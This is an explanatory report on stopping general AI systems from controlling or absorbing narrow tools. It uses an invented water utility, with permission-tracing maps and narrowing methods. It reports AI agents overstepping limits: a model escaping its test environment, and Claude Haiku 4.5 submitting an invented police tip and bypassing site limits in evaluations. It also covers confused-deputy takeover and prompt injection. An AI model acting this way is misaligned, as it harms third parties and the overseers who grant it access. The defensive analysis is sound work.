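# Using narrow AI tools without letting a general AI system take them over: separation and limits on autonomy

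## What it means for a general AI system to take over a narrow one

A narrow AI system does one kind of work, such as forecasting electricity demand or scheduling pumps. Many organisations now run such systems alongside general ones, chiefly large language models that read mail, write code and operate other software. These general systems increasingly work in critical infrastructure too, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

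A general AI system that shares a network with a narrow one can come to determine what the narrow one does. It may call the narrow system, supply its inputs, break into it, rewrite it or replace it. An owner who wants people to keep directing the narrow system can separate the two by cutting or restricting the connections between them. The owner can also limit how much either system does without a person's decision.

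### Narrow and general systems, tools and agents

A narrow system is competent in one domain or task and can do little outside it. A general system is competent across many domains; the usual example is a frontier language model with tools, such as a search engine or a command-line terminal. According to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), developers train a narrow system for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain it for a new one, while a general system also handles tasks it wasn't trained for and can learn new ones while in use.

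The two kinds also differ in how far an owner can predict them. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. Its scope and behaviour are predictable even though its results are not, and Aguirre treats this as another way to define narrow AI. With a general system, all three are hard to predict. An owner who lets a general system take over a narrow one therefore loses the assurance that the machine will only do one sort of thing.

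Whether a system is a tool or an agent does not depend on how broad it is. Tool AI is directed by people and does not pursue goals of its own over time; it may be narrow or fairly general. An agent plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They list six capacities that a system may have more or less of: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among them, planning, and learning from the outcome. The seventh is autonomy, which is the exercise of the other six without outside control. On their account, even a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up is a low-grade agent.

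To someone designing a deployment, autonomy means how far a system acts without a person deciding each step. Authority means what the system is permitted to, and technically can, read, change or command, including what it can bring about through other programs. A system can easily have much of one and little of the other. A float valve that shuts off a tank has high autonomy but little authority, because it acts without asking anyone but can do only one thing. An office assistant that asks for approval before every step but holds an administrator's password has little autonomy and a great deal of authority, and only its habit of asking keeps it from using the password without approval.

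### Placing systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre, a physicist who argues for building tools instead of general autonomous systems, describes AI by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the risks are gravest when all three are high, and that a system with only one is easier to manage. His examples are an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor capable. A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow.

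The table places four well-known systems on the same scheme.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | Chooses every move, takes no action outside the game | One game | Above the best human players |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None; people decide what to do with its predictions | One scientific task | Beyond human ability at that task |
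| ChatGPT in its early versions | Low; it only answers prompts | Wide | Near a typical person on many tasks |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | High; it works through many steps in terminals and other software | Wide | High, above all in programming |

A program can be both narrow and an agent, as AlphaGo is. Chai and Railton call it a specialist agent because it learned by self-play to choose moves that maximise its long-run reward. Aguirre classes it as capable, narrow and very controllable. Both descriptions fit because AlphaGo can affect only what is on the board. On Chai and Railton's account, AlphaFold is not an agent, because it only predicts. By the same reasoning, a weather model that issues forecasts would not be an agent either.

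The chatbot and the coding agent are more similar than the table suggests. Aguirre notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping other software around it, and that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others. He doubts that anyone can build a very general and capable system that others could not easily make autonomous. A product's position in the table therefore depends on its configuration. The vendor can change that position with an update that adds tools or removes an approval step, and the customer may notice little difference.

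### An invented water utility

Take a water utility that does not exist, with figures invented for easy arithmetic. It has eight sites. Each site has a storage tank with a floor area of 500 square metres, and the water in the tank must stay between 1.0 and 4.5 metres deep. The greatest net inflow, meaning water pumped in minus water drawn off, is 0.25 cubic metres a second. Dividing that flow by the floor area gives the fastest possible rise:

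0.25 ÷ 500 = 0.0005 metres a second, or 1.8 metres an hour.

A tank filled to 3.0 metres can therefore reach its upper limit in 50 minutes, but each pump setting lasts an hour.

The utility runs two AI systems. A narrow model proposes 24 hourly pump settings a day, from 0 to 100, for each of eight sites. It produces only these 192 numbers a day. The office staff use a general assistant, a language model that reads mail, runs code and calls other software. The utility bought it for paperwork.

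### Unauthorized control and absorption

People use "takeover" for two events. One is unauthorized control, in which a general system determines what a narrow tool does without the owner's permission. The other is absorption, in which a general system incorporates the narrow tool or replaces it, usually with the owner's consent.

A general AI system can take unauthorized control of a narrow one without an attack or any hostile aim of its own. Suppose the pump model's overnight run fails and a clerk asks the assistant to fix it. The assistant can run code, so it restarts the model with the newest demand figures it can find. Those figures are from last week, so the model proposes 192 settings that are out of date. The assistant chose the model's inputs that day, although nobody at the utility had decided that it could.

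A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a deliberate takeover. A company lets an AI agent handle procurement approvals and letters to vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, mail and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An intruder then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look ordinary because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few rights gets a party with many rights to act for it. The scenario is illustrative and isn't evidence of how often this happens. But the intruder need not be human, and a general AI system with access to the same minor tool would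 have the same opportunities.

Absorption leaves even less of a trace. At the utility it might go like this:

- An operator asks the assistant to put each morning's pump schedule into a summary mail. The assistant only reads.
- The demand forecast sometimes changes at midday, so the utility lets the assistant start the pump model again. This saves an operator a login.
- Notices of maintenance arrive by mail, and the assistant already reads mail. It begins to fill in the model's inputs.
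- The operators have accepted a hundred schedules without a change. Their manager makes acceptance the default unless someone objects within half an hour.
- The licence for the pump model comes up for renewal. The assistant turns out to write schedules that look just as good, and the utility lets the licence lapse.

Each of these decisions is sensible, and the utility would probably approve any of them if it considered that one alone. By the fourth, the assistant decides what the pumps do on most days, and after the fifth no narrow system is left. An intrusion detector would not catch any of this, because every access is legitimate. Testing the pump model before the last step would not help either, because the model is still as narrow and accurate as when the utility bought it. The earlier steps change who chooses its inputs and whether anyone looks at its output.

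The way companies build general systems also adds to the pressure towards absorption. Aguirre describes recent systems as composites, in which one model supplies the core ability, others may do narrower jobs, and ordinary software connects them to tools. A pump model with a clean interface is an obvious candidate for one of the narrower jobs. Aguirre does not regard composites as bad in themselves, and he favours those whose parts people can monitor and understand. A utility might be right to absorb its pump model deliberately. The concern is that a utility could gradually reach an arrangement it would have refused if someone had proposed it all at once.

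### Trust boundaries, least privilege and operational technology

Three terms from computer security and engineering come up constantly in work on this problem.

A trust boundary is a point in a system where software checks data or commands because their source is not trusted. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends controls wherever information enters or leaves an AI system, including user inputs and calls to tools, and strict limits on what one agent passes to another. At the utility, one such boundary is between the office assistant and the pump model. A check there could require 24 numbers per site, each from 0 to 100, and reject everything else. This would block a hidden command or stray text, but not 24 settings of 100, which have the right form and could overfill a tank by midday.

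Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the authority its task needs. Designers break it mostly for convenience. For example, they might let a calendar bot see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, shows that how much authority a program needs depends on the design of its interface. On a Unix computer, a user can copy a file by giving the program "cp" two file names. Because the user might name any of their files, "cp" must have the user's rights to all of them. The user can get the same result from the program "cat" by having the command shell open the two files first and pass only those along, so "cat" needs authority over only two files. The pump model could work the same way. It receives the day's figures and returns 192 numbers, so it doesn't need mail, the internet or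 a terminal.

Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and signals. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, including industrial control systems and building automation. NIST also publishes a handbook on securing it, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). For the utility, the practical difference from office systems is that a clerk can correct a mistaken email, but no one can put back water that has overflowed a tank. In their 2026 guidance, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents built on language models only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Under that guidance, the utility could use such an agent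 to summarise mail but not to set pumps.

### What can the general system cause the pumps to do?

The utility's access records might accurately show that the assistant has no permission to operate any pump, yet the assistant might still be able to affect the pumps through another program. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to the things it reaches directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including effects through other programs. If Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file. Karp and Miller (2026), in a mailing-list exchange on the same distinction, give the example of someone who may call a service that updates a database, and who therefore has authority to make that update. The pump model is like that service, and the pumps are like the database.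 If the assistant can change what the model reads, and the pumps follow what the model writes, the assistant has some authority over the pumps.

An engineer can work on the question of how much the assistant can affect the pumps in stages, starting by tracing the permissions from program to program. If no chain of permitted connections leads from the assistant to the pumps, the assistant cannot affect them by any permitted route. If there is a chain, the answer depends on how the programs along it behave. A gateway, which is a simple program in the middle that passes only messages of an agreed form, can limit the assistant's possible effects to a small, precisely defined set. Miller and Shapiro point out that analysts who look at permissions alone, and so treat every program as hostile, miss the protection that such intermediaries provide. However, their own analysis concerns models of access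 control rather than real implementations, and it sets aside covert channels. A general system that can find and exploit software flaws may have routes that appear on no diagram of permissions.

The utility's design must therefore establish what the general system can cause the pumps to do. A forecast of what the assistant will probably do would be less reliable, because its own makers cannot fully predict the scope of its behaviour, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to plan on the assumption that agents may behave unexpectedly. The question applies whether or not anyone has consented to the general system's control, so the utility can also guard against absorption by asking it again whenever someone proposes a convenient new connection. The answer should be in physical terms. The utility could live with an assistant that can make tomorrow's schedule late, but the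 engineers should revise the design if the assistant can take any of the eight tanks past 4.5 metres within the hour.

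## Deciding whether a narrow tool will do, and whether it will stay narrow

An organisation that wants to automate a job can choose conventional software (which follows rules a programmer wrote), a narrow model, a general model restricted to one task, or a general agent. Each option is less predictable than the one before, so it makes sense to start with conventional software and move down the list only when it isn't good enough for the job.

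### Matching the system to the job

The water utility could use conventional software, such as a rule that starts a pump when a tank falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4. An engineer can read the rule and predict everything it will do. If the utility only needs to keep the water between 1.0 and 4.5 metres, it needs no AI. It has a reason to buy a model if it also wants to pump when electricity is cheap, because the right settings then depend on tomorrow's demand at eight sites, which is hard to capture in a rule.

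How far a tool should go beyond a rule depends on whether someone can define the task in advance, whether errors are easy to catch, and whether testers can measure what the system can do outside its task.

A narrow model suits pump scheduling because the task is easy to define. The day's figures go in and 192 numbers come out, and this will still be true next year. Answering customers' letters is much harder to define, because people write about things nobody listed beforehand, so it probably needs a general model.

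A short program can also catch most bad pump schedules before anyone uses them. The change in a tank's depth over an hour is the net inflow per second times 3,600, divided by the floor area of 500 square metres. The program repeats this sum for 24 hours at eight sites and rejects any schedule that takes a tank below 1.0 or above 4.5 metres. It would catch the schedule of 24 settings of 100, which has the right form but could overfill a tank. It would miss errors caused by a wrong demand forecast. No comparable program exists for an agent with the goal of cutting the electricity bill, because the agent might change pump settings, write to the supplier or do something nobody expected.

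Abilities outside the task are hardest to measure in a general model. A tester can describe the full range of outputs from a model that can only return 192 numbers. With a language model told to discuss only pumps, the tester may find a hundred other things it can still do and can't know whether there are more. A strict interface limits the effects of those abilities but doesn't remove them from the model.

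| Option | Suits a job where | What the owner cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | A programmer can write the rule down | Bugs, and cases the rule leaves out |
| Narrow model | Inputs and outputs are fixed but the rule is too hard to write | Bad answers on unusual days |
| General model restricted to one task | Inputs vary, as letters do, but someone can check the output | Hidden abilities that an attacker or an update brings back |
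| General agent | The steps themselves differ from case to case | Actions that nobody thought to test |

The utility could sensibly use more than one of these. A narrow model could schedule the pumps while a restricted general model turns each maintenance notice into a site number, a start time and an end time. A clerk can check those three items against the original notice in a few seconds.

Whichever system the utility picks, a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre says that a guarantee should give the probability of an event and a reason to believe that figure. If the pump model produced a bad schedule on 3% of days, independently of one another, the chance of 100 good days in a row would still be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). A hundred good schedules are therefore compatible with about eleven bad days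 a year. This calculation also assumes that the operators would have noticed a bad schedule.

### The case for tools

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making future AI agents friendly. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked powerful AI that is not an agent. His text, which another writer reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its main example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

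Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a data set. The tool then displays that action, along with its likely results and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. Programmers can separate calculation from execution in most software, so he thought they could leave execution out of very capable AI too. He also saw no reason for such a tool to deceive its user, because it would have no goal that deception would serve.

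The pump model fits this description, since it calculates settings and an operator decides whether to use them. But a programmer could turn it into an agent by adding a few lines of code that send the settings to the pumps. Readers of the repost raised the same objection, that anyone with the technology to build a strong tool can also build a strong agent.

Karnofsky's reply to another objection shows how a tool could change gradually. Critics had said that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, and that its developers could later let it skip human review of particular steps once those steps clearly worked. Skipping any one review may be reasonable, but the invented utility lost control of its pumps in the same way, by dropping checks that no longer turned up problems.

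In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) considers an economy of AI systems rather than a single program, a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Each system provides a service, such as translation or engineering design, and some services develop new ones. Together they amount to general intelligence, and agents are just one class of product among them. Drexler argues that even AI research could accelerate this way without any system that rewrites itself, and that general agents would offer no compelling extra value. He also warns that such services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

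Drexler later revised part of this picture because of language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers now specialise such a model with further training or a prompt, so a product with one function may well have a general model inside. Drexler still thought that the services model described most real uses of AI, but he also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that someone would probably build them.

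Aguirre argues that tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI. He points out that some of the most capable systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are much narrower than a language model. Physicists and medical researchers could use them to work faster without an artificial physicist or doctor. He concedes that some cures would arrive later and that narrow systems may have weaknesses that others can exploit. He accepts the delay because people could still build more general systems once someone had shown them to be safe. His argument is about what humanity can postpone, whereas the utility only has to decide whether a narrow model schedules pumps well enough.

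### Scientist AI, a general system without goals

A tool can also be broad. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a broad and very capable system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals.

Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on three parts of agency: affordances, the actions open to a system; goal-directedness, its preference for some outcomes over others; and intelligence. They claim that a system needs all three to pose loss-of-control dangers, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. Scientist AI has no goal-directedness, and its only affordance is to compute probabilities. A narrow tool has limited intelligence instead, and its owner can limit its affordances too. They think people might safely operate even a narrow agent, such as a self-driving car, if its abilities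 and actions stay within its domain.

Scientist AI would consist of a world model and an inference machine. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. Each theory T gets a weight according to how well it predicts the data D and how short it is:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits).

The inference machine then answers a question X by averaging over the theories, so the probability of an answer Y is

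P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T.

Suppose two equally short theories explain a tank's past readings equally well, but one predicts that tomorrow's schedule will flood the tank and the other that it won't. The system should then report a 50% chance of a flood. Ordinary training often lets a model rely on one theory and report a probability close to 0 or 100%, which is dangerous if that theory is wrong.

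Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from another system's proposed action and blocks the action if that probability is above some threshold. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. That rules out using a small pump model to check a frontier agent. The design is still a research plan. Nobody can compute the sum over all theories exactly, and researchers have so far tried the methods for approximating it only on theories that come from particular domains and have short descriptions.

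### Do agents displace tools?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents on both economic value and intelligence.

The economic argument is that a person who approves each step slows the whole process. If that person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a trader takes up half the time of each decision, a faster algorithm can at most double the speed, which no high-frequency trading firm could accept. People may also make the results worse. Branwen reports that in "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, humans at first improved on the program's choices. By about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

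Speed matters much less at the utility, which needs only one schedule a day. If the model runs the evening before, a half-hour review delays nothing. The chess example is more worrying, because operators who have approved a hundred schedules in a row may no longer be checking them. The utility can leave the depth calculation to a program and ask the operators to look at cases that people can judge better, such as a burst main that doesn't show in the data yet.

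Branwen's argument about intelligence begins with a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has learned when to act. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does. He also gives many examples where choosing actions improves learning. A clinical trial that adapts to its early results can stop sooner than one with a fixed number of patients. A neural network can devote more computation to the important parts of its input, and a training program can select the examples from which a model will learn most.

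Most of these choices happen inside the computation or during training and require no authority over anything outside. A pump model can learn which demand figures matter without being able to send mail. Its developer can train it with a highly adaptive process and then deliver a model that no longer changes. Drexler's report likewise treats learning and competence as separable. The proof compares only performance, while the utility also cares about predictability. If a narrow model meets the requirement, a slightly better agent may not be worth the extra uncertainty.

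The evidence from 2025 on whether specialised or general systems perform better is mixed. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent systems in any domain are now general. For example, the best models at coding and mathematics also know about Roman history and recipes. Aguirre's examples of speech recognition and scientific prediction are exceptions, and Michaud and colleagues note that a self-driving car doesn't need training on a broad collection of text. General models may have the clearest advantage in work that resembles their written training data, but that is a guess from a few examples.

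The utility can compare the two kinds of system on its own work. It gives each candidate last year's figures one day at a time and collects 365 schedules, or 70,080 settings. A program then calculates what the tank depths and the electricity cost would have been. Suppose both candidates keep every tank within its limits and the general model saves slightly more electricity. Choosing the narrow tool would then cost the utility slightly more, in return for a system whose outputs it can describe in full. Branwen's argument gives the utility a reason to refuse that cost only if a competitor can put it out of business, and water utilities seldom have such a competitor.

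*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to let the AI act as an agent. The AI is itself one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective one. This is plausible for a general model that writes plans in ordinary language. The pump model cannot propose such a plan, because a list of 192 settings cannot express it. Whoever specifies a tool's output therefore also decides which plans it can recommend.

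### Agents made of tools

Systems that are not agents can form an agent when combined. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could happen with Scientist AI. A user writes a program that queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some goal. The program carries out the answer, feeds the new observations back in and repeats the query. Scientist AI only answers questions, but the whole loop has a goal and acts on the world. Bengio and colleagues also warn that several narrow systems might collude.

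People can take the program's place in such a loop. Branwen points out that Google Maps has large effects on traffic because so many drivers follow its suggestions, and that this can make the roads in an area worse. At the utility, an operator who enters every schedule without reading it completes the loop between the pump model and the pumps.

Drexler argues in his report that a system of many agents is not equivalent to a single agent and need not pursue any one goal. That is true of services that merely exist side by side, but it offers little reassurance once a program connects them to pursue a goal. Aguirre's preference for composite systems with visible parts is more useful here, because someone has to build the connections and an engineer can list them. The utility should therefore apply the tests for choosing a system to the whole arrangement as well as to the pump model. If the office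 assistant reads the tank levels, requests a schedule and sends it on, the utility is running a general agent, even though the model that calculates the settings is still narrow.

### The commercial pull of general models

Suppliers have their own reasons to prefer general models. Serving thousands of customers with different needs from one model is cheaper than maintaining a separate model for each. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, adds that laboratories make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. It also claims that developers cannot reliably produce docile tools, because training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, a language model that broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. That incident is a reason for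 caution about general models trained on hard problems, but a buyer can learn little from it about a model that can only return pump settings.

The market has mostly moved as Branwen expected. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* looked back after eleven years and credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing systems that generate text on request. But it judged that Branwen's prediction was winning, because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. Branwen also expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow adoption, and the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is an example of this kind of restraint.

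A utility can resist market pressure to adopt general AI for longer than a trading firm can, but it can't make a supplier keep selling a narrow product. It might ask for the right to keep running its existing version on its own computers after the supplier stops selling it. Without that right, the utility may have to choose between a general model and no model at the next contract renewal.

### How developers make a model narrow

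The most direct way to make a narrow model is to train a new one on data from a single domain, so that it learns little else. Most developers of specialised models instead fine-tune a general model, continuing its training on examples from the domain. This improves the model's skill in that domain but does not guarantee that its other skills are gone.

Other methods produce a smaller model from a large one. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" network assigns to possible outputs on the chosen task. In pruning, a developer removes the parts of the large network that matter least to that task. A developer can also train a network to lose a skill, which researchers call unlearning.

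Michaud and colleagues studied how well these methods work. They expected narrow systems to be cheaper to run, and possibly safer, because such systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand and verify. Their experiments examine whether a network can learn a narrow skill without broader training, and whether a developer can separate one skill from the others in a network that has many.

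### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

For the first problem they invented a task in which complicated skills build on simple ones. It uses parity, which is 1 if a group of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if the number is even. Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stood for its own group of four task bits, and the network had to learn from examples which bits were in the group. When one control bit was on, the correct answer was the parity of its group. When all four were on, it was the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

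The researchers trained 40 networks on the 16-bit task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of the 16-bit task and the four simple ones, and 27 learned it. Most of those needed no more than 200 million examples.

The simple tasks help because a network that has learned to calculate the parities of the four groups doesn't have to find all sixteen bits at once. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. If the four parities are 1, 0, 1 and 1, they contain an odd number of ones, so the answer to the large task is 1. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of the network calculates the four parities and the second layer combines them. Networks with two such layers learned faster and more often than networks with one, of which 19 out of 40 succeeded. But the single-layer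 networks also benefited from the simple tasks, so this explanation can't be complete.

This result may help explain why general models do so well at narrow jobs, though the researchers caution that their task is contrived and that nobody knows how strong the effect is in real work. The broad training that helped also consisted of simpler parts of the same skill. A pump model might similarly benefit from training on the demand of a single street or the filling of a single tank, but the experiment gives no evidence that training on unrelated subjects such as history would help.

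### Why skills are hard to cut out

For the second problem, the researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and tried to keep one while removing the other. They switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much this changed the errors on the wanted task. Then they deleted neurons, starting with those that had the least effect.

Pruning quickly degraded the wanted skill, because that skill was spread over many neurons. Another 1,000 steps of training restored it. But in many networks, similar training also restored some of the unwanted skill, which pruning had damaged but not removed. In others, the unwanted skill was gone. The outcome depended heavily on the random numbers the network started from, which a developer can't interpret in advance.

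Adding a penalty during further training on the wanted task worked better. For each neuron g with weights θᵢ, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and then adds up the results:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²).

Training with this penalty pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted task needs those neurons. The network became sparse, and the researchers could prune it further. They could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

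They then tried two larger and more natural cases. The first was a small network that recognises only even handwritten digits, with a target of 97% accuracy. For a network of a given size, pruning a general digit recogniser required fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. The second was a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, pruned to specialise in Python code. Pruning followed by further training again beat the alternatives, though they call this result tentative. The comparison assumes that someone has already trained the general model.

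After further training, pruning the language model at random worked about as well as removing the neurons that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model apparently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned digit and language models could still do outside their tasks. The experiments on those models therefore show only that pruning can shrink a model without much loss of the wanted skill. Only the artificial parity networks provide evidence that a developer can also remove an unwanted skill, and the penalty was important in that case.

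A buyer should ask for the same kind of evidence. If a supplier has cut a general model down to one job, testers can briefly train a copy on another job and compare it with a new network of the same size. If the copy learns much faster, it probably still contains part of the old skill. No one yet knows whether strong and truly narrow models are possible in every domain. Michaud and colleagues think it depends on whether general models consist of many specialised mechanisms, which a developer could transfer separately, or of a single method of reasoning that is hard to divide.

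### Signs that a tool is becoming general

A narrow tool can become more general after an owner has chosen it, and some of the changes look like ordinary improvements.

A new kind of input is often the earliest sign that a tool is becoming less narrow. The pump model reads numbers, so it can take a maintenance notice only as a site and two times. If the supplier adds a box where operators can paste the notice itself, the product will need a component that understands language. It will then be open to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. Adding a column of rainfall figures would be a much smaller change.

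Memory matters because a system that starts afresh each day cannot carry over a plan from the day before. Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires a lasting record of it. The pump model may still need some memory, such as yesterday's final tank levels. The utility should be more careful about letting the model write free-text notes to itself, because nobody can predict what the notes will contain or how they will affect later schedules.

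Tool calls extend what a model can do. Suppose an update lets the pump model fetch a weather forecast from the internet. If an ordinary program downloads the forecast from a fixed address and passes on the temperatures, the model only has a new input. But if the model's output sets the address, the model can now act outside the utility, and an engineer should trace that connection as if it belonged to a new system.

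The supplier may also replace the underlying model without changing anything the operators see, so the product's 192 numbers may now come from a general model. Possible clues are a much larger file, a new need for an internet connection, or sensible responses to inputs that used to cause an error. To check for the last of these, the utility can keep a short set of requests unrelated to pumps and run them after every update. A strict interface might hide the change from these checks, so the contract should require the supplier to identify the underlying model and give notice before replacing it. If the supplier refuses, the utility should plan as though the pump model were a general model restricted to one task.

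## Finding the routes by which a general system could gain control

A general system can gain control of a narrow tool, even one that works well, through the tool's surroundings, such as the files it reads, the accounts it runs under and the people who act on its results. To find these routes, an engineer maps everything around the tool and traces each connection outward from the general system.

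### Drawing the map

The engineer starts by listing every component. At the water utility, these include the pump model, the office assistant and the pump controllers, along with things people easily forget, such as shared folders, login services, backups and the operators. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes typical connections at modern plants: an operator checks the plant from home, a vendor logs in from another state, and a transformer streams its measurements to the manufacturer's website.

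The list may be hard to complete. According to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, a Japanese report on a press briefing about industrial security, some companies don't know how many control devices they own, because each factory or warehouse picks its own. The list should also include jobs that one program has handed to another. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical example in which an officer suspends a logistics system, but an agent working for that system keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service.

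For each component, the engineer records what it can read, write and command. A simplified version for the utility might look like this:

| Component | Reads | Writes | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Mail, web pages, shared drive | Mail, shared drive | Office software |
| Meter program | Water meters | Demand file on the shared drive | Nothing |
| Pump model | Demand file, tank levels | Schedule of 192 settings | Nothing |
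| Operator | Schedule, mail | Mail | Pump controllers |
| Supplier | Error logs, mail from the utility | The pump model's code | Restarts of the pump model |
| Pump controllers | Operator's settings | Tank levels | Pumps |

The engineer then turns the table into a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. An arrow runs from A to B if A can change something that B uses. For example, if the pump model reads a file, an arrow runs from the file to the model. Solid arrows can show connections that the utility allows, and dashed arrows can show those that would need a stolen password or a software flaw.

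To find everything that a general system g can influence, the engineer begins with the set R₀ = {g} and repeatedly adds whatever the arrows lead to:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : there is an arrow from some u in Rₖ to v}.

The search ends when a round adds nothing. With the office assistant as g, the first round adds the shared drive and the mail system. The second adds the pump model, the operator and the supplier. The third adds the schedule and the pump controllers, and the fourth adds the pumps.

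This search shows whether a route exists, but the engineer also needs to list every route, because closing one may leave another open. Routes matter if they end at the tool's inputs, code, credentials or outputs. Outputs are included because a general system that can alter them doesn't need to influence the tool itself.

The least obvious path at the utility runs through the shared drive. The assistant can write to the drive, which holds the demand file that the pump model reads every evening. The assistant can therefore influence the pumps although it has no access to them. It might do so by accident, for example by restoring an old copy of the file.

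Suppose the altered file overstates demand at one site by 0.05 cubic metres a second, and the model schedules that much extra pumping. The water level in the tank then rises by 0.05 × 3,600 ÷ 500 = 0.36 metres an hour. Starting from 3.0 metres, it passes the 4.5-metre limit after about 4 hours and 10 minutes. The program that checks schedules for overfilling would not detect the error, because it uses the same demand file.

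The map shows two other paths. The assistant can send mail to the operator, who commands the pump controllers, and to the supplier, who writes the pump model's code. Both paths belong on the map even though neither works unless a person acts on the message.

General systems can gain control by six kinds of route, and incidents from 2026 include examples of most of them. Most of these incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers measure a model's abilities by telling it to break into a practice target. The testers had usually switched off some of the safeguards in the models' public versions.

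### Authorised calls

A general system could gain control through access that the tool's owner has allowed. For example, an office assistant allowed to restart the pump model at midday could run it 50 times with slightly different forecasts and pass on only one of the schedules. The assistant would then have chosen the schedule, even though the pump model calculated every number in it.

An agent can misuse a permission without breaking any of its written rules. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide, and the model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police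 flagged the tip as spam and did not pursue it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months later.

Anthropic disclosed this case and others on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the break-ins it had reported earlier that year.

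The form cases are the most relevant to authorised calls. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. The models could reach live forms in tasks that didn't require them to submit anything, so they had more access than the tasks needed. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

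### Content that the tool reads

A general system can also influence a tool by writing or altering what the tool reads. It could give the pump model a false number. A language model that reads maintenance notices is vulnerable to false data and also to prompt injection by a stranger or another AI system.

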